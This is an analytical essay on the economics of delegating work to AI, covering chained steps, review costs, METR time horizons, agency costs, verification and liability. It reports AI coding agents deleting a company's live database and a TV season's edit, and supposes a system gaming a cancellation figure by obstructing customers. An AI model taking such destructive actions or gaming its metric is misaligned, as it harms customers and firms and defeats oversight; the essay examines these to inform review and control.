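Economists usually expect each step to go to whoever can do it at the lower cost. This may not hold when AI does several steps in a row and a person reviews only the final result, because giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds a review.

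Suppose AI has a 95% chance of collecting the right customer records, an 80% chance of comparing them correctly, and a 95% chance of writing an accurate report from a correct comparison. Each review takes the manager an hour, and she could do the comparison by hand in an hour. If the comparison were the only step, she should do it herself, because leaving it to AI would take her 1.25 hours on average. But if she does it as part of the whole job, she also has to review the records beforehand and the report afterwards, which brings the average to 3.11 hours. If AI does all three steps and she reviews only the final report, the average is 1.39 hours. She would still save time by leaving the comparison to AI even if it got the comparison wrong nearly two times in three.

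The order of the steps therefore matters, as well as the number that suit AI. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI always completes half the steps successfully but succeeds at the other half only 10% of the time. A person needs five units of time to do any step, and managing an attempt with AI takes one. If easy and hard steps alternate in a job of ten, the firm does best to use AI on each easy step separately, which takes 30 units in total. If the five easy steps come first, the firm can manage them as a single chain, and the total falls to 26.

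A lecturer does research, slides and examples in one block before class, so AI can do them together, whereas a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, warned the MIT Sloan School of Management that a single task that is very hard for AI "is going to undermine the entire operation" (Burnham, *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*).

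### Hand-offs between workers, and why adoption comes in jumps

The model also includes the cost of handing work from one employee to another. A worker's hourly wage is proportional to the sum of the skills her job requires, because the firm pays for all of them whichever one she is using. A job's cost is this wage multiplied by the total time she spends doing its tasks and handing the work to the next person. Dividing work among specialists keeps wages down but adds hand-offs.

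In one example, a job has a long, simple step (skill 2, four hours) and a short, difficult one (skill 4, two hours), with a five-hour hand-off between them. Two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, while one worker who does both steps costs 6 × 6 = 36. Suppose AI then reduces both steps to skill 2 and two hours. One worker now costs 4 × 4 = 16 and two cost 18, so merging the jobs is cheaper even though the hand-off still takes five hours. Demirer and colleagues keep the hand-off time fixed because they use it to represent unwritten and social knowledge that AI can't easily pass on. They accept that AI may speed up other parts of a hand-off, such as summarising earlier work.

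Another example shows how a gradual improvement in AI can lead to a sudden reorganisation. The first step is short but needs a highly skilled person and is hard for AI. The second is long and simple, and AI does it well. If *α* is the quality of the AI system, the system completes the first step with probability *α*⁶ and the second with probability *α*.

| AI quality, *α* | Cheapest arrangement | Total cost |
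|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | People do both steps | 18 |
| 0.5 | AI does the second step | 14 |
| 0.7 | AI does the second step | 12.9 |
| 0.77 | The firm switches to a chain of both steps | About 12.5 |
| 0.9 | Chain of both steps | 4.2 |
| 1 | Chain of both steps | 2 |

Improving the system from 0.5 to 0.7 saves only 1.1, while improving it from 0.77 to 0.9 saves more than eight. The cost doesn't jump at the switch, because the two arrangements cost the same there, but a further small improvement saves more than 30 times as much as it did just before. The highly skilled worker's job also disappears at that point. A firm whose savings from AI are leveling off could therefore be close to a large change, with little sign of it in its accounts.

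Shahidi told Burnham that until a firm reaches the threshold, the costs of adopting AI "dominate the gains". That claim goes further than the model, which includes no adoption cost, so a firm in it is never worse off for having AI available. Real firms pay for integration and training, so losses before the threshold are plausible, but the model provides no evidence for them.

### Three tests on American occupations

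Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chains in data on 872 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks. Earlier researchers had labelled which tasks AI could speed up. Demirer and colleagues counted 2,347 tasks as ones people actually do with AI, based on Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with its Claude models. O\*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks in an occupation, so they asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put the tasks in a sensible sequence.

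If firms form chains, AI tasks should be next to each other more often than chance would place them, and they were. The average run of AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, longer than when the researchers shuffled the tasks or the AI labels at random 1,000 times.

Occupations whose suitable tasks are scattered should also use AI less than those whose suitable tasks are grouped. The researchers measured scatter by merging neighbouring suitable tasks and dividing the number of tasks left by the original number. With a broad definition of suitable tasks, occupations that scored 0.1 higher had a share of AI tasks 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower. With a narrow definition, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Some of the effect under the broad definition may come from how many tasks suit AI, however they are arranged. The scatter measure falls when an occupation has more broadly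 suitable tasks, but the comparison adjusts only for the number of narrowly suitable ones.

The third test compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or after it was. When the comparison was limited to tasks that O\*NET classes as the same detailed activity, the gap shrank to four or five points, and tasks two places away made no difference.

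The weakest part of this evidence is the order of tasks, which came from GPT-5-mini. The researchers tried ten other prompts and got broadly similar sequences, with about 80% of task pairs in the same order. The shuffling shows that the model's order isn't random, but it doesn't show that anyone works in that order. A language model may list similar tasks together, such as all the writing. Because similar tasks tend to be about equally suited to AI, this grouping would produce runs of AI tasks even if nobody had chained them together.

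The conversations can't show a chain directly, because two neighbouring tasks both count as done with AI even if a person read the first result carefully before asking for the second. Demirer and colleagues had to combine augmented and automated tasks because Anthropic's labels don't record whether one result went straight into the next step. When they looked at automation alone, the effects of neighbouring tasks were smaller and often statistically insignificant. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The test results are consistent with the model, but the case for chains still rests mostly on the arithmetic and therefore on its assumptions.

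### When the last review has to do more work

The formula assumes that reviewing a chain takes no longer than reviewing its last step. At 90% per step, a chain of five still takes less review time than separate reviews if each of the four earlier steps adds less than about 34 minutes to the one-hour review. If checking five steps takes five times as long as checking one, the chain takes 8.47 hours of review instead of 1.69, compared with 5.56 for separate reviews. When review time grows in proportion to the number of steps like this, a chain never saves human time, however good the system is.

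Chains therefore suit work whose final result is easy to test, such as the import repair. They suit the analysis of cancellations less well, because the manager would have to inspect the hidden steps to judge it, which would undo much of the saving.

Another assumption in the model is that the reviewer recognises every failure. Suppose she catches 80% of faults when she reviews a single step, but only half of the failed chains, because most of the work is out of sight. With a 90% success rate per step, about 26% of the chains she accepts are faulty, compared with 10% of the jobs she reviews step by step. The chain takes 1.26 hours, and the separate reviews take 5.43 hours. The chain still saves time overall unless a fault she misses causes more than about 27 hours of rework, not counting any damage outside the firm.

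This assumption matters a great deal in the example with the sudden switch. When the firm adopts the chain, AI completes the difficult first step only about 21% of the time, and the firm has replaced the highly skilled worker with one who has only the skill for the second step. That worker has to notice when AI fails at a step she couldn't have done herself. If she can't, the firm should switch later or keep the highly skilled worker as the reviewer.

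The formula assumes that failures are independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose half the company's jobs are easy, so AI completes every step, and half are hard, so it completes each step 80% of the time. The average is still 90%. A chain of five steps now succeeds at the first attempt 66% of the time instead of 59%, yet the expected human time rises from 1.69 hours to 2.03, because hard jobs are still hard when retried and their repeated failures outweigh the time saved on easy ones. The manager can limit this by breaking a job into smaller pieces after its first failure.

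Some features of real work make chains cheaper than the formula implies. An AI system may notice at the fourth step that the second went wrong and go back to fix it. A reviewer who finds a fault can often ask for a repair, whereas the formula assumes that the system starts again from the beginning. Whether these savings outweigh the other problems depends on how reliable AI systems are over long stretches of work.

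### Reliability on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It records how long people need for a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

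METR updated these measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

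A horizon gives only one point on a curve, and a firm needs the rest of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant failure rate fits METR's data, as if an AI agent had the same chance of going wrong in every hour of work. This is the chain formula with hours in place of steps. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *L* is

0.5^(*L*/*T*).

If the failure rate is constant, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. In the spring of 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% horizon at only about 3.1 hours. The older GPT-5 shows a similar gap. METR's figures for it, as relayed in a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with the 44 minutes that a constant failure rate implies.

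These models failed on short tasks more often than the constant rate predicts. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the METR data and found that a failure rate that falls during the task fits about as well as a constant one. His version replaces the exponent *L*/*T* with (*L*/*T*)^*k*, where *k* is between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Both of the gaps above correspond to a *k* of about 0.7. If the rate does fall this way, an agent that gets past the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour, so long stretches are more reliable than the chain formula implies and short ones are less so.

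The curve may be even more irregular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steeply beyond that. If the same holds for a firm's work, combining several five-minute steps into a half-hour one reduces reliability only slightly, and a firm that reviews every five-minute step is probably wasting time.

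The horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 16 hours could then really be 7 hours or 37. A firm can use the trend to plan, but it has to test different chain lengths to find its own.

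### Cost per success on longer tasks

Doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of having a person do it. With AI, the cost per success rises faster, because each attempt takes more computing and usually more review, and a smaller share of attempts succeed. The table shows the review time per success for a model with a 16-hour horizon, assuming a review takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task. The 20% is somewhat optimistic, since the experts in OpenAI's GDPval study needed 27%.

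| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Review time per success | Success with a falling failure rate (*k* = 0.7) | Review time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 0.95 hours | 77% | 1.04 hours |
| 8 hours | 71% | 2.3 hours | 65% | 2.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 50% | 6.4 hours | 50% | 6.4 hours |
| 40 hours | 18% | 45 hours | 27% | 30 hours |
| 80 hours | 3% | 512 hours | 12% | 136 hours |

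Once fewer than one attempt in five succeeds, reviewing the attempts takes longer than doing the task by hand, even if the AI system costs nothing. This happens when tasks are about 37 hours long if the failure rate is constant, and 53 hours if it falls. Both limits are proportional to the horizon, so if the horizon doubles in under four months, they do too, and any chain length a firm chooses will probably be out of date within a year.

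Dividing the 80-hour task into ten eight-hour pieces would reduce the review to 23 or 25 hours, plus the time needed to specify and assemble the pieces. When review time grows in proportion to length, longer pieces save only specifying and assembly time. When a review takes the same time at any length, and the failure rate is constant, total review time is lowest with pieces about 1.44 times the 50% horizon, or 23 hours for this model. Most work falls between these two cases, so the best length for a piece depends largely on how long the fixed part of a review takes, such as recalling the context and opening the files.

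Computing costs are no longer negligible either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. At that scale, a firm would notice the cost of rejected attempts.

In the same report, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, doubling the length would have cut the success rate from 46% to about 21%, well below the estimated 35%. Researchers may have chosen which long tasks to hand over, which would raise the 35% figure.

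Taken at face value, these rates favour the longer stretch. Two short tasks, each with an hour of review, require 4.35 hours of human time, while one task twice as long requires 2.86. The longer task still saves time if its review takes less than about 1.5 times as long as the review of one short task. Reviewing only the end can therefore save human time even when the system fails on most attempts, provided that the reviewer notices the failures and the system can succeed on a later attempt.

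But an agent that completes under half of tasks lasting two to four hours is far from a horizon of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that benchmarks greatly overstate how long AI can work unaided on real research. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A demanding standard makes *q* low for every step, so chains offer little benefit.

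Success also depends on the kind of step. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. One failed step of this kind in the middle of a chain makes the whole chain useless. A firm can let AI run for a long stretch up to a decision that calls for judgement, have a person make it, and then start another chain.

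### A larger deliverable or a whole goal

Somebody still judges the result of a longer chain of steps before anything depends on it. Suppose the software company's AI system analyses the cancellations, picks out the affected customers, drafts an offer and repairs the import code without any review in between, then gives the manager all of it as one package. She has given up her say over the intermediate steps, but no customer has received anything, and she can reject the whole package. The system can still be output-directed, aiming only to produce a package that she will find good.

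The arrangement becomes whole-goal delegation if the system acts in the world before the manager reviews its work. It might send three versions of the offer to 500 customers each to see which one keeps the most customers. The chain formula no longer applies then, because it includes only the review time lost when an attempt fails, and the manager can't take back a sent email the way she can discard a bad draft.

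It also becomes whole-goal delegation if she judges the system by outcomes. Waiting to see whether cancellations fall, and rewarding the system if they do, gives it an incentive to lower the figure by any available means, whereas accepting or rejecting the package after reading and testing it gives the system an incentive to make a good package. Checking the new code against a set of invoice files isn't judging by outcomes in this sense, even though it tests what the code does, because the test happens before release and affects no customers.

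The length of a stretch doesn't determine whether the system acts before anyone reviews its work. A week of work in a closed test environment can still end in a deliverable for review, while a system that changes a live price has acted within ten seconds. Longer stretches are more likely, though, to reach a point where the system needs something from outside, such as a customer's answer or a supplier's quote. The firm then has to stop the work there for a review or let the system act without one.

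Removing that last review often saves little. If each step has a 99% chance of success, reviewing all 100 steps individually takes 101 hours of human time, while reviewing only the end of the chain takes 2.7. That saves 97% of the human time, and the firm still judges the work before it has any effect. Removing the final review could save at most another 2.7 hours per job. Whole-goal delegation saves more money when the work can't proceed without acting, when waiting for a reviewer is expensive, or when judging the final result takes a person nearly as long as judging the steps would have.

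## What a firm risks by handing over the goal

A firm that gives an AI system a whole goal no longer pays people to split, specify and assemble the work, but it still needs someone to watch the system. The system may do things the firm didn't want, and may harm customers before anyone at the firm notices. Economists have long studied these problems between owners and managers and between employers and staff, and much of what they found applies to AI with some changes.

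### The parts of an agency cost

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) describes an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to him. It divides agency cost into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring is what the principal spends to observe and control the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that he won't harm the principal in certain ways, or that she will be compensated if he does. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her.

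At the software company, monitoring would include setting the system's budget, listing the actions it is forbidden to take and having the manager read its logs. Writing the rules takes little work because the same rules cover every copy of the system, but reading the logs takes a lot of the manager's time.

The vendor has to provide the bonding, since the system owns nothing it could forfeit. Jensen and Meckling used their theory to explain why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors and why firms that borrow propose restrictions on themselves. An AI vendor has a similar reason to pay for outside tests of its system or to promise compensation for some kinds of failure.

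When people delegate to other people, residual loss comes largely from self-interest, but the definition doesn't depend on the motive. If the system misreads the goal and emails the two clients the sales director promised to leave alone, the company loses as much as if an employee had done it out of spite.

Suppose the company spends $60,000 a quarter on integration. Delegating the goal would require $15,000 of monitoring and add $5,000 to the vendor's price for guarantees. Delegation saves money only if the residual loss stays below $40,000, or $1 for each of the company's 40,000 customers. The company can get the first three figures from its accounts, but it has to guess the residual loss.

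### Rewarding the figure

The manager could try to save on monitoring by judging the system on the cancellation rate alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why that can backfire. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

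In a simple version of their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks and maximises

*α*₁*t*₁ + *α*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the efforts, *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the rewards per unit, and *C* is the cost of the total effort. If nobody can measure the second task, *α*₂ has to be zero, and any reward for the first task then draws all the effort to it. When the second task matters enough, the principal does better to pay a fixed wage, provided the agent will do some work without a bonus.

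Suppose the AI system has $10,000 to spend on reducing cancellations. Each $1,000 spent on the import tool keeps four customers, each worth $500. Each $1,000 spent on making cancellation harder delays ten departures until the next quarter, earns the company nothing and causes $1,500 of complaints and refunds. A system that optimizes only this quarter's figure will spend everything on the second option. This will reduce the quarter's departures by 100 instead of 40, but the company will lose $25,000 instead of gaining $10,000.

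A person would neglect the import tool because their attention is limited. An AI system with more computing power could repair the tool and still obstruct customers, so extra capacity doesn't solve the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers actions that improve a measure without doing the work, such as manipulating accounts, and those are the greater worry here. A firm that buys a finished system usually doesn't control the rewards used in training, but it can create a similar problem by naming one figure as the goal.

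Their theory suggests restricting what an agent may do, especially where performance is hard to measure. A firm can let a salesperson on commission do more personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission gives the salesperson a reason to return to the job. The manager could similarly bar the AI system from changing the cancellation page, though this would also prevent it from improving the page.

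Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. But the company would have to split the goal again to do this, with AI repairing the import tool under strong pressure for results and a person deciding how to treat customers.

### The right to overrule

A manager who delegates a goal usually keeps the right to overrule the system. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called this right formal authority and called effective control over decisions real authority. Real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who knows little about the options will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends.

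If the system makes 500 decisions a week about offers and discounts, and the manager needs five minutes to understand each one, reviewing them all would take her about 42 hours. In practice she might look at 50, and the system effectively controls the other 450. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgency and lenient rules among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. An AI system that works quickly and produces a lot will tend to create both overload and urgency.

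Aghion and Tirole found that giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control. An AI system probably doesn't need that encouragement, since it can search for options just as thoroughly when somebody else will choose among them. If so, a firm that hands the goal to an AI system loses control without gaining the initiative that would justify the loss with an employee, though it still saves the manager's time.

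Who has the right to decide also affects who gathers information. A manager who no longer chooses the offers has less reason to learn why customers leave, and after a year she may not know enough to take the job back. This makes delegation harder to reverse than it looks at the start, when she still remembers how to do the work.

### How much damage a missed fault does

How much a firm should review also depends on the damage done by the faults that reviewers miss. As an invented example, suppose a job has five steps, AI completes each one correctly 90% of the time, and a review takes an hour. Reviewers miss 5% of faults in single pieces and 30% of faults in the finished whole. If they accept a faulty result, it causes damage equal to *D* hours of work.

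When somebody reviews every step, each attempt passes with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so the five steps take 5.52 hours of review on average. About 2.7% of the accepted jobs contain a fault. When somebody reviews only the end, an attempt passes 71.3% of the time, so review takes 1.40 hours, but 17.2% of the accepted jobs are faulty. The total costs are

5.52 + 0.027*D* for reviewing every step, and
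1.40 + 0.172*D* for reviewing only the end.

If nobody reviews anything before it takes effect, 41% of jobs are faulty and the cost is 0.41*D*.

| Damage from a faulty result | Review every step | Review only the end | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 10 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 40 hours | 6.6 hours | 8.3 hours | 16.4 hours |
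| 100 hours | 8.3 hours | 18.6 hours | 41.0 hours |

A firm loses the least time overall by reviewing nothing when the damage is below about 6 hours, only the end when it is between about 6 and 28 hours, and every step when it is above that.

The second limit depends heavily on how well the reviewer can see faults in the whole. If she missed only 5% of those too, the total for reviewing the end would be 3.0 hours when the damage is 40 hours, and it would stay lower than the total for the other kind of review until the damage reached about 630 hours. When the damage is 40 hours, the two totals are equal if she misses about 21% of the faults in the whole.

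Some faults, such as the mismatched definitions of a small business, are easier to see in the finished result. A firm can test which effect is stronger in its own work by planting known faults in single pieces and in finished results, then counting how many the reviewers catch in each.

The table's figures also hold only if the firm bears all the damage. Suppose a faulty result does 40 hours of damage, but 36 of those fall on customers who never complain. For the firm, *D* is then 4, and it loses 1.6 hours per job if it reviews nothing, 2.1 if it reviews only the end, and 5.6 if it reviews every step. But if it reviews nothing, the firm and its customers together lose 16.4 hours per job, about two and a half times as much as if it reviews every step.

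### When checking costs more than it is worth to the firm

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this gap between private and total cost. They expect the cost of automating work to fall faster than the cost of verifying it, leading firms to increasingly deploy work that nobody has checked.

In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

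*c*_H = *w* × *t*/*S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is her experience, and *t* is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out. A compiler reports some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Catalini and colleagues count this delay as a cost even if the expert spends little of it working, because she is responsible for the result until then.

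A firm automates a task when AI can do it for less than a person's wage. It verifies the result only if *c*_H is below its verification budget *B*, the most it is willing to pay for safety. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the paper calls the runaway risk zone. A firm may deploy AI there anyway, betting that its share of the losses from a failure will be less than the cost of checking.

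The problem gets worse over time as people lose experience. People learn to judge work largely by doing it, so a firm that gives routine work to AI also stops training its future reviewers. In the model, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If that time halves, experience eventually halves and verification costs twice as much. Experts may also charge more as they become scarce. No single firm has to pay for all of this, since it can hope to hire people trained by another firm.

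The harm to others grows with the product of three quantities: the amount of AI work, the share of it that nobody has verified, and how far the systems have drifted from what people want. If AI does 1,000 units of work, 60% of it is unverified and the drift is 10%, the harm is 60 units. Catalini and colleagues say the harm stays hidden at first because the work passes automated tests and meets its targets. One of their examples is code that works but contains a security weakness that nobody discovers until an attack.

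All of this is theory, and some of it follows from definitions. Once software can carry out a check, such as running a unit test, that check counts as execution in the model. Verification is by definition the part that still needs people, which is why computing power alone doesn't make it cheaper. The share of checking that firms can automate matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't measure it.

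The production side of the model also gives no value to unverified work, even when the systems do exactly what people want. In the five-step example, 59% of the unreviewed jobs were correct, and a firm could have used them. The real loss from skipping verification should therefore be smaller than the model implies, at least where most of the work is good.

Not all the paper's historical examples show harm to outsiders. Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow, the American property company whose pricing model overvalued the houses it bought until the company quit buying homes in 2021. The case shows how long good figures can hide a fault, but Zillow itself bore much of the loss, so a firm in that position already has a reason to check its model more carefully.

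### How review can lapse without a decision

In practice, an employee often decides whether to verify AI work, and her manager may not know. Catalini and colleagues write as if the firm decides. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, instead model an employee who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and pass the result on unchecked (pure delegation).

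If *p*_w is the employee's chance of success by hand and *p*_a is the AI system's, a delegated task succeeds with probability

*p*_a + (1 − *p*_a) × *φ* × *p*_w,

where *φ* is the chance that she finds an error when there is one. After finding it, she does the task again by hand. A higher *φ* takes more effort, and some people are better at finding errors than others.

In the paper's standard example, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the firm, which also bears a loss equal to 30% of her effort. Suppose the task takes her two units of effort by hand, and she is too poor at finding the system's errors for checking to be worthwhile. She chooses pure delegation because it saves her two units of effort and loses her only 1.4 from the lower success rate. The firm loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and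 saves 0.6 from her reduced effort, which leaves it two units worse off.

A better AI system can increase the firm's loss. Another employee might be just as poor at checking but need only one unit of effort to do the task. With the 65% system, she would save one unit by delegating and lose 1.4, so she works by hand. If the system improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7 by delegating, so she switches. The firm is now one unit worse off than before the improvement.

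These switches are abrupt because each employee in the basic model delegates everything or nothing, so a small change in effort or ability can reverse her choice. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the amount delegated, the switches become more gradual, but employees still delegate more than is best for the firm. By contrast, employees who are good at finding errors can become more valuable with AI.

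Nobody in the model is lazy or mistaken about the system, and the firm never decides to stop reviewing. Its policy may still require review, and its records may contain an approval for every result. If the success rate is easy to observe, the firm will eventually notice that it has fallen from 75% to 65%. If the rate is hard to observe, as with the analysis of cancellations, the firm may never find out.

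Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities, using data from doctors who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without AI. One doctor working alone matched the expert answer on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With AI, the same doctor did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't offer it as a test of their theory.

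They suggest rewarding employees for checks the firm can observe, which makes verified delegation more attractive in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning applies here too. A reviewer rewarded for how long she keeps a document open has a reason to leave it open while doing something else. Rewarding her for finding planted faults would be harder to abuse.

### Two agents that went too far

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, while working on a routine job in a test environment. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some couldn't find the records of people who had come to collect their cars. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that three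 months of reservations had disappeared and that the company recovered its data two days later.

The losses fell on PocketOS, the rental businesses and the people waiting for cars, although only PocketOS had chosen to use the agent. The main reported change came from Railway, which hosted the database. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours after every request of this kind, so customers can undo the deletion.

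This change reduces the damage when an agent deletes something, but it doesn't make the deletion less likely. In the five-step example, if the damage fell from 40 hours to three, reviewing nothing would take the least time overall. A firm that wants to delegate more can start by making actions reversible, which may cost less than reviewing them. That doesn't work for a sent email or a price that a customer has already accepted.

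Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* attributes the incident to missing controls, including the lack of human approval for irreversible steps. PocketOS had given the agent a routine task, not a whole goal, so a narrow assignment offers little protection when the agent has wide access. Handing over a whole goal still carries more of this risk, because a system needs access to many parts of the business to pursue a goal on its own.

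In the second case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The people who had made the programme bore the first loss, as months of editing were gone and they had no season to broadcast.

### Where the law requires a person

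For some decisions, the law limits how much a firm can save by removing people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, dismissal and credit scoring. A firm that uses such a system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

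These duties have not taken effect yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each result, so a firm can comply and still let a system run for long stretches. The software company's campaign to keep customers also isn't on the list of high-risk uses. So for most business goals, the Act lets the firm choose between splitting the work and delegating the goal.

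California's legislature passed a more direct rule in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Such a rule would keep a person involved in a particular decision however good the system became. If a manager needed three hours to consider each dismissal properly, a firm that dismissed 50 people a year would spend 150 hours a year on these decisions. But the manager could instead read the system's summary and agree in five minutes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a law can give her formal authority, but she has real authority only if she also has the time and information to disagree.

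Professional sign-off makes the signer responsible for the result. Engineers seal drawings, auditors sign their opinions, and a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into it. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Signers who face such penalties have a reason to check the work themselves, and they will charge for the time and the risk.

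### Who pays when something goes wrong

Courts and legislators have so far given firms little room to blame the AI system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

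From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will apply to software as well as physical goods. People will be able to claim from the maker of a defective product for injury and some other losses without proving negligence. The rules protect individuals, so a business like PocketOS couldn't use them to recover its own lost income. It would have to rely on its contracts with suppliers, which often cap what the supplier has to pay.

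In Catalini and colleagues' model, liability works by raising the verification budget *B*. In the earlier example, customers bore 36 of the 40 hours of damage and the firm had no reason to review anything. If customers could recover all their losses from the firm, it would lose least by reviewing every step. Liability has much less effect when customers never discover the harm, can't prove where it came from, or have claims too small to pursue. A small firm may also be unable to pay for a very large loss, so it will give that loss too little weight.

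Insurance could cover such losses, but insurers have become cautious. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose insurer adopts them must bear the loss itself or buy separate cover. Catalini expects such cover to become a business of its own, and told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that the companies that understand these risks well enough to underwrite them will profit.

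An insured firm has less reason to prevent losses, a familiar problem with other kinds of insurance. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a proposal by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz to subsidise fire extinguishers, because homeowners with fire insurance invest too little in preventing and fighting fires. An insurer of AI systems could similarly lower the premium for firms that keep logs, make actions reversible or have a person approve large payments. The firm would then pay for some human review because its insurer had found it worthwhile.

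## Giving the splitting, checking and assembling to machines

A firm that wants its people to spend less time splitting, checking and assembling can give those jobs to other AI systems or to ordinary software without handing over the whole goal. At the software company, one system could propose plans for reducing cancellations, others could produce the pieces, and another could check that the pieces fit together. The manager would choose a plan and review the finished package. If each campaign now takes her 12 hours, and choosing and reviewing would take three, the company would save nine hours per campaign and still decide what reaches customers. Handing over the whole goal could save at most three more. Whether the company saves the full nine hours depends on how well machines do the jobs she gives up.

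### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Software already does some of the checking. For example, a program can run the troublesome invoice files through each new version of the import code. A machine-checked proof can go beyond those particular files and establish that an imported invoice always has the same total as the original. The programs that run tests and check proofs don't rely on what an AI model has learned, so they won't repeat its errors. People still have to decide what to test or prove, and most business goals are harder to state than an invoice total.

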